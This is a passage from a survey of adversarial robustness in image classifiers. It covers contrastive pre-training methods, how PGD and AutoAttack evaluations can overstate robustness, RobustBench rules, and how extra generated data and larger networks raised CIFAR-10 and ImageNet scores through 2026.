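Researchers do the last step, fine-tuning, in three ways. Linear fine-tuning freezes the network and trains only the new layer, on clean images. Adversarial linear fine-tuning also trains only the new layer, but on attacked images. Adversarial full fine-tuning trains every weight on attacked images, which amounts to ordinary adversarial training from a better starting point. Because the two linear versions leave the rest of the network unchanged, they show how much robustness the contrastive stage produced.

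Yu and colleagues tested RoCL on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Their PGD attack used five restarts of 40 steps:

| Fine-tuning of RoCL | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 32.47% | 24.11% |
| Adversarial linear | 42.58% | 31.81% |
| Adversarial full | 50.33% | 46.69% |

Kim and colleagues reported that RoCL's robustness was comparable to that of adversarial training with labels. AutoAttack results support this only after full fine-tuning, which is itself adversarial training with labels. With the network frozen, PGD overestimated RoCL's robustness by 8 to 11 points, far more than it does for most adversarially trained networks.

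### ACL and AdvCL: a better starting point

In *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tried to improve the starting point for adversarial training. They compared three versions of their method, ACL. The first attacks both augmented views of each image, and the second attacks only one. The third, which worked best, applies the loss separately to a clean pair and an attacked pair and adds the results.

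ACL also keeps two sets of batch normalisation settings, one for clean images and one for attacked ones. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs using their average and spread, which differ between clean and attacked images, so a single set of values would suit neither.

*When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method called AdvCL. RoCL and ACL attack randomly cropped pictures, but an attacker at test time alters the whole picture, so AdvCL attacks the whole picture and compares it with two clean crops. With linear fine-tuning, this raised accuracy under PGD from 42.48% to 50.19%. Adding a version of the picture that keeps only fine detail, such as edges and texture, raised accuracy by another quarter of a percentage point.

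AdvCL also gives the network substitute class labels during pre-training. A separate network, already trained on ImageNet, extracts features from each CIFAR image, and a clustering algorithm groups the images by those features. The group numbers serve as labels for an adversarial training term. This gives AdvCL indirect access to ImageNet, which the other methods lack, but the advantage seems small. With groups from a network trained only on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 50.10%, compared with 50.45% for the full method and 48.89% without groups.

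Fan and colleagues compared the three methods with adversarial training on a ResNet-18. These are their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255:

| Pre-training | Linear, clean | Linear, PGD | Linear, AutoAttack | Full, clean | Full, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with labels | 79.77% | 44.40% | 42.22% | 79.86% | 46.19% |
| RoCL | 79.90% | 39.54% | 28.38% | 81.01% | 47.88% |
| ACL | 77.88% | 42.87% | 39.13% | 82.19% | 49.27% |
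| AdvCL | 80.85% | 50.45% | 42.57% | 83.62% | 49.77% |

With linear fine-tuning, AdvCL beat adversarial training by six points under PGD but by only 0.35 points under AutoAttack. This is still notable because AdvCL used no human labels until the last layer. With full fine-tuning, it led by 3.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 points on CIFAR-100 (24.72% against 21.61%), and its clean accuracy was higher on both.

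The size of this gain depends on the baseline. Bui and colleagues' plain adversarial training reached 48.81% under AutoAttack with the same architecture, only one point below AdvCL. In Pan and Yao's tests, PGD training with weight averaging, which needs no pre-training, reached 50.49%, though perhaps on a different network. Pre-training may also help larger networks less. Jiang and colleagues raised accuracy under PGD from 49.36% to 52.82% on a ResNet-18, but only from 55.46% to 56.72% on a WideResNet-34-10.

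The benefit is much clearer when labels are scarce. Jiang and colleagues used only 1% of the CIFAR-10 labels, or about 500 images, and had a network predict the rest. Without pre-training, the final network scored 41.88% on clean images and 30.46% under attack. ACL pre-training raised these figures to 75.66% and 50.67%. With 10% of the labels, it raised clean accuracy by almost six points but robustness by less than one. They measured robustness with PGD, and AutoAttack would probably give lower robustness figures throughout, but the gain at 1% is too large to be due only to the choice of attack.

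### Is an attacked picture a good partner?

Yu and colleagues object to treating an attacked image as just another version of the original, because this can create a conflict they call identity confusion. If an attack moves the features of a cat image next to those of a dog image in the same batch, the contrastive loss pulls the clean cat towards its attacked copy, and so towards the dog, while also pushing it away from the dog.

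Their remedy is to make the attacked copy do most of the moving. They split the similarity into two parts:

sim_α(zᵢ, zⱼ) = α · s(zᵢ → zⱼ) + (1 − α) · s(zⱼ → zᵢ)

The arrow shows which features move. In s(zᵢ → zⱼ), training holds zⱼ fixed and adjusts only zᵢ. If zᵢ comes from the clean image and α is 0.2, the clean image's features receive 20% of the pull and the attacked copy's receive 80%. Both parts have the same value as the ordinary similarity, so changing α changes the gradient of the loss but not its value. Yu and colleagues start with a low α and raise it towards 0.5 as the attacked copies move closer to the originals.

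In a simplified version of the method, a fixed low α raised clean accuracy from 78.90% to 81.29% and left accuracy under PGD almost unchanged. With α set to 1, so that only the features of clean images moved, the features of all images collapsed to a single point. Both results support the idea that the features of clean images should not be pulled too strongly towards those of their attacked copies.

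Methods that combine contrastive losses with adversarial training can treat attacked images as hard negatives. If an attacked image of a cat has features that resemble a dog's, the loss gives it a larger weight when pushing it away from that dog. Without labels, the loss would also push two cats apart, so the combined method corrects for negatives that may belong to the same class.

The AutoAttack results in the appendix are mixed, although the abstract states that the approach consistently outperforms earlier methods. On CIFAR-100, adding the combined loss to AdvCL raised robust accuracy by 0.6 to 1.9 points, depending on the fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, it lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 points with linear fine-tuning and 0.9 points with adversarial linear fine-tuning, but raised it by 0.7 points, to 50.28%, with full fine-tuning. For RoCL with adversarial linear fine-tuning, accuracy rose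 by a point under PGD but fell from 31.81% to 30.37% under AutoAttack.

Yu and colleagues used only PGD to test the networks that had no contrastive pre-training. TRADES reached 53.27% accuracy under PGD and 81.00% on clean images, while their improved version of AdvCL reached 53.74% and 83.93%. Contrastive pre-training thus raised clean accuracy by almost three points at about the same robustness. Long pre-training can also do harm, as AdvCL did worse after 1,000 epochs, the published setting, than after 400.

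### ASCL: using the labels from the start

If labels are available, the contrastive loss can treat all images of the same class as positive pairs. Bui and colleagues do this in Adversarial Supervised Contrastive Learning (ASCL). They add the loss directly to adversarial training, so there is no separate fine-tuning stage.

The ASCL paper first measured two average distances in feature space, one between images of the same class, including attacked ones, and one between images of different classes. Adversarial training reduced both, so it drew each class together but also brought different classes closer. Networks with a lower ratio of same-class to different-class distance tended to be more robust. The ratio was 0.64 for an adversarially trained ResNet-20 and 0.49 for ASCL. Unlike PCL's margin, this measure includes how far attacks move the features, but it is still an average over all the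 wrong classes.

In its best version, ASCL compares a picture only with others in the batch that the network currently gives the same predicted class. Those with the same label are partners, and those with a different label are negatives. ASCL therefore compares a dog with a shark only if the network predicts the same class for both. By the end of training, this rule kept 42.8% of the possible partners and 6.3% of the possible negatives.

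Bui and colleagues measured the effect of adding the contrastive loss to adversarial training on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Contrastive loss | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | No | 78.8% | 36.1% |
| ResNet-20 | Yes | 80.1% | 34.7% |
| ResNet-18 | No | 82.75% | 48.81% |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 85.02% | 50.31% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | No | 84.93% | 51.12% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Yes | 87.70% | 52.80% |

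The ResNet-18 and the WideResNet each improved by more than 2 points on clean images and by at least 1.5 points under attack. This is the best evidence that adding a contrastive loss improves adversarial training, since little else differed in the comparison. The ResNet-20 lost robustness, but its training recipe also differed, so its small size may not be the reason.

For the ResNet-20, much of ASCL's advantage came from a KL penalty like the one in TRADES. That penalty alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 36.1% to 40.0%. Adding the contrastive loss raised it to 40.9%, and selecting the partners and negatives raised it to 42.0%. If AutoAttack was run on 1,000 images here, as in the general description of the tests, each of the last two gains amounts to only about ten images.

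### ANCRA: more accurate under attack than without one

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robust Representation in Adversarial Training*, report much larger gains for ANCRA. For a ResNet-18 trained with PGD and ANCRA, they measured 85.10% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, 89.03% under 40 steps of PGD and 59.15% under AutoAttack. Their network trained with PGD alone scored 42.14% under AutoAttack.

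The PGD result cannot be a true robust accuracy, because it is higher than the clean accuracy. PGD must have corrected more errors than it caused.

ANCRA has two parts. The contrastive part takes an image and an attacked image of another class, and penalises the network if it assigns both to the same class. In the other part, called reverse attention, the network makes a first prediction, multiplies each feature by that feature's weight for the predicted class, and classifies the result.

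An example shows how reverse attention can mislead an attack. Suppose a picture of a cat has the features (2, 1), and the weights are (1, −1) for cat and (−1, 1) for dog. The first scores are 1 for cat and −1 for dog. Multiplying the features by the cat weights gives (2, −1), and the final scores become 3 and −3. As long as the first prediction is "cat", the final cat score equals the sum of the two original features, so an attacker following its gradient tries to lower both. But to change the first prediction, the attacker has to raise the second feature above the first.

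Zhou and colleagues designed an adaptive attack that also uses the first prediction. It lowered the PGD accuracy of the same network from 89.03% to 54.43%. The new accuracy is almost five points below the network's AutoAttack score, so standard AutoAttack had also overestimated its robustness.

ANCRA's other results show further signs of gradient masking. ANCRA with TRADES scored 82.96% under white-box PGD but only 60.66% on adversarial examples made on a plain TRADES network. Adding reverse attention to a finished PGD-trained network, without retraining it, raised accuracy under PGD by 31 points. Reverse attention rarely changes the first prediction, so adversarial examples made on the original network should mostly still work.

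Zhou and colleagues tested two larger networks with an adaptive version of AutoAttack. Adding ANCRA to TRADES raised accuracy under this attack from 51.11% to 51.85% on one network and from 50.79% to 51.99% on the other. These gains of about one point are a better estimate of the method's benefit than the 17-point gain on the ResNet-18.

### Two recent methods

Ghosh, Kumar and Sur (2025), in *C-LEAD*, describe contrastive learning for adversarial defence as previously unexplored, although RoCL had used it five years earlier. Their method pairs each image with two attacked copies, one from PGD and one from the Carlini–Wagner attack, and then trains a linear layer on the frozen network. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.03, they report accuracy under PGD of 68.67% for a ResNet-50, 61.01% for a ResNet-34 and 31.27% for a ResNet-18.

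These figures probably overestimate the method's robustness. Ghosh and colleagues tested it with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack but not with AutoAttack, and their PGD seems weak. It left their undefended networks with 13% to 16% accuracy, although PGD usually brings such networks close to zero. FGSM, which takes only a single step, lowered the defended ResNet-50's accuracy to 55.28%, further than PGD did. Raising the perturbation budget from 0.03 to 0.08 lowered the ResNet-34's accuracy under PGD by less than three percentage points.

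The evidence is stronger for the method in *Cluster-Guided Adversarial Perturbations for Robust Contrastive Learning* (Seo, Han and colleagues, WACV 2026). The method first trains a network with SimCLR on clean images and groups its features into clusters, using 60 to 90 clusters for CIFAR-10. The attack then pushes each image away from the centre of its own cluster and towards the centre of a distant one. Although the attack uses no labels, moving an image to another cluster usually resembles changing its class, because on average 81% of the images in a CIFAR-10 cluster belong to the same class.

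With a ResNet-18 and linear fine-tuning, accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.09% on CIFAR-10 and 23.12% on CIFAR-100, compared with 42.57% and 19.78% for AdvCL. The CIFAR-10 result is slightly above the 48.81% that Bui and colleagues obtained from plain adversarial training with labels, though the two groups used different training recipes. Training took about 13 hours on one GPU, versus 86 hours for AdvCL.

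The method also did well on STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled training images. It scored 66.09% under AutoAttack, compared with 58.50% for DeACL, an earlier method that also separates clean contrastive training from adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a small vision transformer (a network built from attention layers instead of convolutions) reached only 35.71%, so the results do not carry over to every architecture.

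### Pixels and prototypes for detecting attacks

*Robust Self-Supervised Learning for Adversarial Attack Detection* (Li, Angelov and Suri, Lancaster University, 2024) is the closest work to a pixel-level contrastive defence. Its system combines contrastive losses with prototypes to detect attacked images, but is not designed to classify them correctly.

Training uses three contrastive loss terms. The "pixel mapping" term, which compares whole images despite its name, trains the network to give similar features to two altered versions of an image, using the pair of alterations that makes this hardest. The second term pulls each image towards prototypes, which are the most typical examples in the data. The third uses a memory of earlier images to tell apart images that share a prototype. For each prototype, the memory stores the average features of all the pixels assigned to it.

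Li and colleagues trained the system on ImageNet and tested it on other datasets against seven existing attacks. On CIFAR-10, the largest version correctly identified 94.8% of clean images and 89.0% of attacked ones.

Even with these detection rates, the system would raise many false alarms if attacks were rare. Among 100,000 images of which 100 were attacked, it would catch 89 attacks and flag about 5,200 clean images, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. The seven attacks are also designed to fool only a classifier. An attacker who knew about the detector could search for a change that fools both, so measuring how much protection the system gives would require testing it against this kind of adaptive attack.

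## How data and scale raised the scores of adversarial training, 2019 to 2026

Extra images and larger networks have improved the robustness of adversarial training far more than contrastive losses, which added at most a few points. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the public model of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% under AutoAttack, while the leading model on RobustBench scores 73.71%. Both were trained with PGD attacks, and the newer one uses the TRADES loss from 2019.

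### What RobustBench admits

Croce and colleagues started the leaderboard because it was often unclear which defences worked, even after more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples. Researchers who enter a model must have published a paper and must share the trained weights, privately if they prefer. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. They accept researchers' own AutoAttack results only provisionally, mark them as unverified, and may delete them if the researchers never send the weights. AutoAttack also prints a warning of possible gradient masking if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

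The leaderboard excludes models with zero gradients, randomness or an optimisation loop, because testing them accurately requires attacks tailored to each model. A randomised model may also classify the same picture differently on different runs, so its robust accuracy has no single meaning. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may bias the leaderboard, since they keep out even good defences of the excluded kinds. They prefer this to listing figures that may be far too high, and they plan to relax the rules if a reliable standard test appears.

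The leaderboard marks models trained on additional photographs, because extra data gives a clear advantage. Generated images are listed only in a note and do not count as extra data. All top ten CIFAR-10 entries use them. The best entry trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images scores 58.09%.

### Unlabelled photographs and larger networks

Adversarially trained networks can be robust on their training images but not on new ones, so more training images are an obvious remedy. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon and colleagues supplemented CIFAR-10 with 500,000 similar, unlabelled photographs. They used an ordinary network to predict a label for each photograph, then trained a robust network on both sets of images with a loss like that of TRADES. Some of the predicted labels were wrong, but only one of the loss's two terms uses labels.

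Their model scores 89.69% on clean images and 59.53% under AutoAttack, according to RobustBench. The original TRADES model, which used no extra images and a slightly different network, scores 84.92% and 53.08%. The extra images seem to have improved both accuracies.

Gowal and colleagues, in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), combined unlabelled photographs with better-tuned training and a larger network. On the leaderboard, their WideResNet-28-10, the architecture that Carmon and colleagues had used, scored 62.80%, so tuning added about three points. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* credits this line of work with weight averaging and label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct class. Their WideResNet-70-16, which has 70 layers, each 16 times the basic width,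 scored 65.88% with 91.10% clean accuracy, so size added about another three points. The larger network has 267 million weights instead of about 36 million, so each training image takes roughly seven times as much computation.

The photographs mattered more than either. Without them, the same large network scored 57.20% under attack and 85.29% on clean images.

### Generated images

Suitable photographs are hard to find for many tasks, so researchers turned to image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. Starting from pure noise, it can then produce a new picture in a series of small steps, and it can do so for a requested class, which supplies the label. RobustBench lists these results for a WideResNet-70-16 trained with different extra images:

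| Extra training images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | 85.29% | 57.20% |
| Unlabelled photographs (2020) | 91.10% | 65.88% |
| 1 million generated images (2021) | 88.54% | 64.25% |
| 100 million generated images (2021) | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| 50 million images from a newer generator (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The last row comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). Its model was trained with half as many generated images, made by a newer generator, and scored more than four points higher on both measures. Other training settings also changed between the rows, so the images may not account for the whole difference.

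These generated pictures help even though the generator learned from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier. They probably help because the classifier no longer sees the same pictures hundreds of times. It therefore cannot memorise how to resist attacks on each one, and has to learn features that also work on new images.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied the share of generated images in the training set. Their network scored 56.85% under 40 steps of PGD when trained on photographs alone, 73.77% when 90% of the images were generated, and 73.56% when all of them were. The classifier therefore hardly needs real photographs in its training set. The 56.85% probably understates what photographs alone can achieve, because Wu and colleagues did not stop training early, and robust overfitting is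 a serious problem with so few images.

### Scaling laws for robustness

By 2023, a developer with fixed computing power had to choose between a larger network, more images and better images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of each. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images from seven generator settings. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. The FID ranged from 35.54 for the worst setting to 1.65 for the best.

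One of the formulas they fitted to the results was

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

L is the TRADES loss on test images, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of training images grows. E depends on neither, so the loss cannot fall below E. For example, if the three terms are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, and α is 0.5, a network four times as large lowers the loss from 0.70 to 0.65. In the full version, B and E also depend on the FID, so this limit is lower when the images are better.

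Adversarial training takes about 7,822 × N × D floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications), where N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of training images. The usual estimate for a language model is 6 × N × D, with D counting words or parts of words. The factor is much larger for images because a convolutional network reuses each filter at every position in the picture, and because each picture first goes through a ten-step attack. To get the best results from a given amount of computation, the network and the number of images should grow at nearly the same rate. According to the fitted formula, a hundred times the computation is best spent on a network about nine times as large and eleven times as many images.

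Earlier networks were too large for the number of images they were trained on. The WideResNet-70-16 from 2023 trained on 100 million images, counting repeats, which by the formula above took about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with less than a third as many weights, 79 million, on more images. It scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. They then used at least five times as much computation, more than 10²¹ operations, to train a WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million images. It scored 73.71%, about two points higher, and still leads the leaderboard.

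The formulas are also useful to developers who care more about the computation needed to run a classifier than to train it. Training a network half the best size takes only about 10% more computation to reach the same loss.

### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues used the same formula to estimate that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, even for a network of unlimited size trained on unlimited images of perfect quality. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time.

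Those 10³⁰ operations are almost a billion times what the record model needed, so the estimate lies far outside the range of the experiments. It also describes WideResNets trained in one particular way, so a better architecture or training method could have a different limit.

Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the record model got wrong under AutoAttack, to find out whether people would do better. The people were right on about 64% of them on average, and GPT-4 on 44%. If the people had also been right on every image that the record model classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

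Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered pictures invalid because they no longer showed their original class clearly. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. An attack on a picture of a horse, for instance, might make it look like a different animal. This challenges the assumption behind the 8/255 budget that such a small change never alters the true class. The separation between classes that Yang and colleagues measured does not rule out such a change of class, because an altered picture can look like a bird without being close to any photograph of a bird.

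Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. These figures are rough, because only three people from one research team were tested and the attack was designed to fool the network, not them. The agreement between the human estimate and the predicted ceiling may be partly a coincidence. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that 100% is the right target on this test.

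### Transformers on CIFAR-10

A vision transformer cuts a picture into small patches and lets the network compare every patch with every other. Transformers usually need more data than convolutional networks, and for years they were less robust on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues trained them on 50 million generated images and obtained these results at 8/255:

| Network | Passes through the data | Clean | AutoAttack |
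|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

A "pass" is 50,000 images, the size of the original training set. At 2,000 passes, the smaller transformer was only 0.6 points more robust than the WideResNet, with a third as many weights and little more than half the computation per image. Most of the later gain came from longer training.

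Wu and colleagues present the larger transformer's 74.97% accuracy under attack as a 3.9-point improvement, but they compare it with a leaderboard entry from 2023. The WideResNet of Bartoldson and colleagues, which trained on 500 million images as the transformer did, scored 73.71%. The transformer beats it by 1.3 points under attack and 2.1 points on clean images. The transformer's clean accuracy is also slightly higher than the 95.19% of *MixedNUTS*, which uses two networks and is five points less robust.

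At the stated speed, the longest run would have taken about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a large block of Google's AI processors.

### ImageNet: the recipe matters more than the architecture

In the list of ImageNet models that Croce and colleagues publish with their code, a ResNet-50 from 2019 has a robust accuracy of 29.22% at 4/255, and another from 2020 has 34.96%. Transformers then became the main architecture, although their first results were not much better. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported 38.61% for Swin-B, a transformer that compares patches mainly within small windows. The network had trained for only ten epochs to save time.

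Swin-B shows how much the training method matters. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) lists a robust accuracy of 47.42% for a Swin-B from a public library of robust models. The version that Liu and colleagues trained for *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) scores 56.16% on the leaderboard, almost 9 percentage points higher, and its clean accuracy is slightly higher too.

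*A Light Recipe* also reports that training with too few attack steps can limit a large network's robustness. Its XCiT-L12, another transformer, scored only 43.78% under AutoAttack after training with one-step FGSM. Ten-step PGD had not revealed the problem, because the network scored higher than a smaller one under PGD but lower under AutoAttack. Training with two steps raised its AutoAttack score to 47.60%.

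Convolutional networks caught up with the help of ConvNeXt, a design that borrows several ideas from transformers. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) changed the first stage of both kinds of network. Instead of cutting the picture into separate patches at once, a few small convolutions process it first. The paper reports a robust accuracy of 50.2% for a ConvNeXt with only 28.6 million weights. The fairest comparisons are between networks of similar size from the same research group:

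| Research group and size | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, base | ConvNeXt-B, 55.82% | Swin-B, 56.16% |
| Liu and colleagues, large | ConvNeXt-L, 58.48% | Swin-L, 59.56% |
| *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, base | ConvNeXt-B, 56.14% | ViT-B, 54.66% |

The two architectures differ by at most 1.5 points, and neither scores higher in every comparison. These results do not support a general claim that either is more robust.

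The largest jump came from scaling up both the model and the data. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with a billion weights on more than a billion web images. The largest earlier robust models had about 200 million weights. Their method, AdvXL, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record.

Web images have captions but no class labels, so AdvXL trains the image network with a contrastive loss to match each picture with its own caption. A second network, the text encoder, turns each caption into a list of features for this comparison. The attack alters the picture to make the match worse. After training, the text encoder's features for the class names can serve as the weights of the last layer.

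Running a full attack on a billion large images would have taken a huge amount of computation, so training has two stages. The long first stage uses images of 112 by 112 pixels and a one-step attack. A much shorter second stage uses images of 224 by 224 pixels and a three-step attack. Wang and colleagues tested this on a smaller transformer trained only on ImageNet. Using small images in the first stage cut computation by 75% and lowered accuracy under 20 steps of PGD only from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the second stage, accuracy was 39.3%.

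AdvXL shows that adversarial training keeps improving with scale, but its 71.0% is not directly comparable with the other results. Bunzel counts 29 of the 30 ImageNet models on the leaderboard as using no extra training data.

### The best scores in 2026

The leaderboard has changed little since 2024. In July 2026, Bunzel noted that its newest model dated from that year, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues as first on CIFAR-10. Researchers continue to use the leaderboard as a standard. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), from September, calls it the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness. But some of the best published results are not on it:

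| Dataset and budget | Best on the leaderboard | Higher published result |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.71% | 74.97%, Wu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 42.66% | 44.07%, Wu and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 59.68% | 71.0%, Wang and colleagues |

The leaderboard figures are the lowest scores under any known attack. Bunzel's top scores, 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet, are higher because they are AutoAttack results for MeanSparse models. Stronger attacks lowered both scores, the ImageNet one to 58.92%.

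*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a component that strengthens some of a network's internal signals and weakens others. It reports a 4.99% improvement under a combination of attacks for an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a small network, on CIFAR-10, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. As with MeanSparse, the gain needs testing with an attack that takes the added component into account.

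### Changes that training did not include

A budget larger than 8/255 can only lower a model's score. The score is also a poor guide to robustness against changes of a different shape. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the l₂ norm, for example, uses a budget of 0.5. An attacker could use all of that on one colour value and move it by 127 steps out of 255, far beyond the 8 steps that the l∞ budget allows. But moving all 3,072 values by 8 steps produces a change with an l₂ length of 1.74, more than three times the l₂ budget, so neither threat model contains the other. A rotation or a small printed patch can exceed both limits, since it may turn dark pixels bright.

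Scale appears to help against some types of attack not used in training. Wang and colleagues trained AdvXL only against l∞ attacks, yet it exceeded the previous best results of models trained this way by about 14 points under l₂ attacks and 13 points under l₁ attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

Fog can cause an adversarially trained network to make more errors than an attack does. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained ones scored 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog lowers the contrast of the whole picture, which is very different from the small changes these networks had learned to resist. Adversarial training does help on average across many types of damage, including noise and blur. One of the more robust WideResNets scored 82.82%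 on pictures damaged in these ways, compared with 73.46% for the ordinary network. Methods designed for such damage do better still, and the best scored 92.78%.

Hagai and Weiss, in *On Adversarial Training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (2024), compared adversarial training with the nearest-neighbour classifier, a simple method that gives each new picture the label of the most similar training picture. Its resistance to attack depends on the distance between classes, as in Yang and colleagues' proof, so it is not tied to one type of attack. On 45 two-class problems, one for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes, it had a higher average accuracy under attack than TRADES. It also beat almost all of 69 released robust models when the attacks differed slightly from those used in the models' training.

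The comparison shows how much adversarial training can depend on the attack chosen for it. It does not make the nearest-neighbour method a practical alternative, because telling two classes apart is much easier than telling ten apart. Bai and colleagues reported that the method's clean accuracy with all ten classes is only about 35%.

### Uneven classes, low confidence and cost

Average robust accuracy can hide large differences between classes. Croce and colleagues broke down the results of the CIFAR-10 models by class and found that robustness varied widely, and that the "deer" class was especially vulnerable to l∞ attacks. The gaps tended to be smaller, relative to the average, in models that were more robust overall. But some training methods widened them, so two models with the same robust accuracy can differ greatly in robustness on a particular class.

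Most of the robust models were also underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their probabilities implied. The average mismatch between confidence and accuracy was 21 percentage points, compared with 4 for an ordinary network. Rescaling the logits after training removed most of this error. Many robust models were worse than ordinary ones at recognising pictures that belong to none of their classes, and extra training data did not help them with this as it did ordinary networks.

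More data has reduced but not eliminated the loss of clean accuracy. Bunzel found that the average clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models rose from 84.56% among those published in 2020 to 93.16% among those from 2023. The ten most robust models are still about 6 points less accurate than the best ordinary model on CIFAR-10, 13 points less on ImageNet and 21 points less on CIFAR-100.

Training also still takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²² operations for their whole study, all on images of 32 by 32 pixels.
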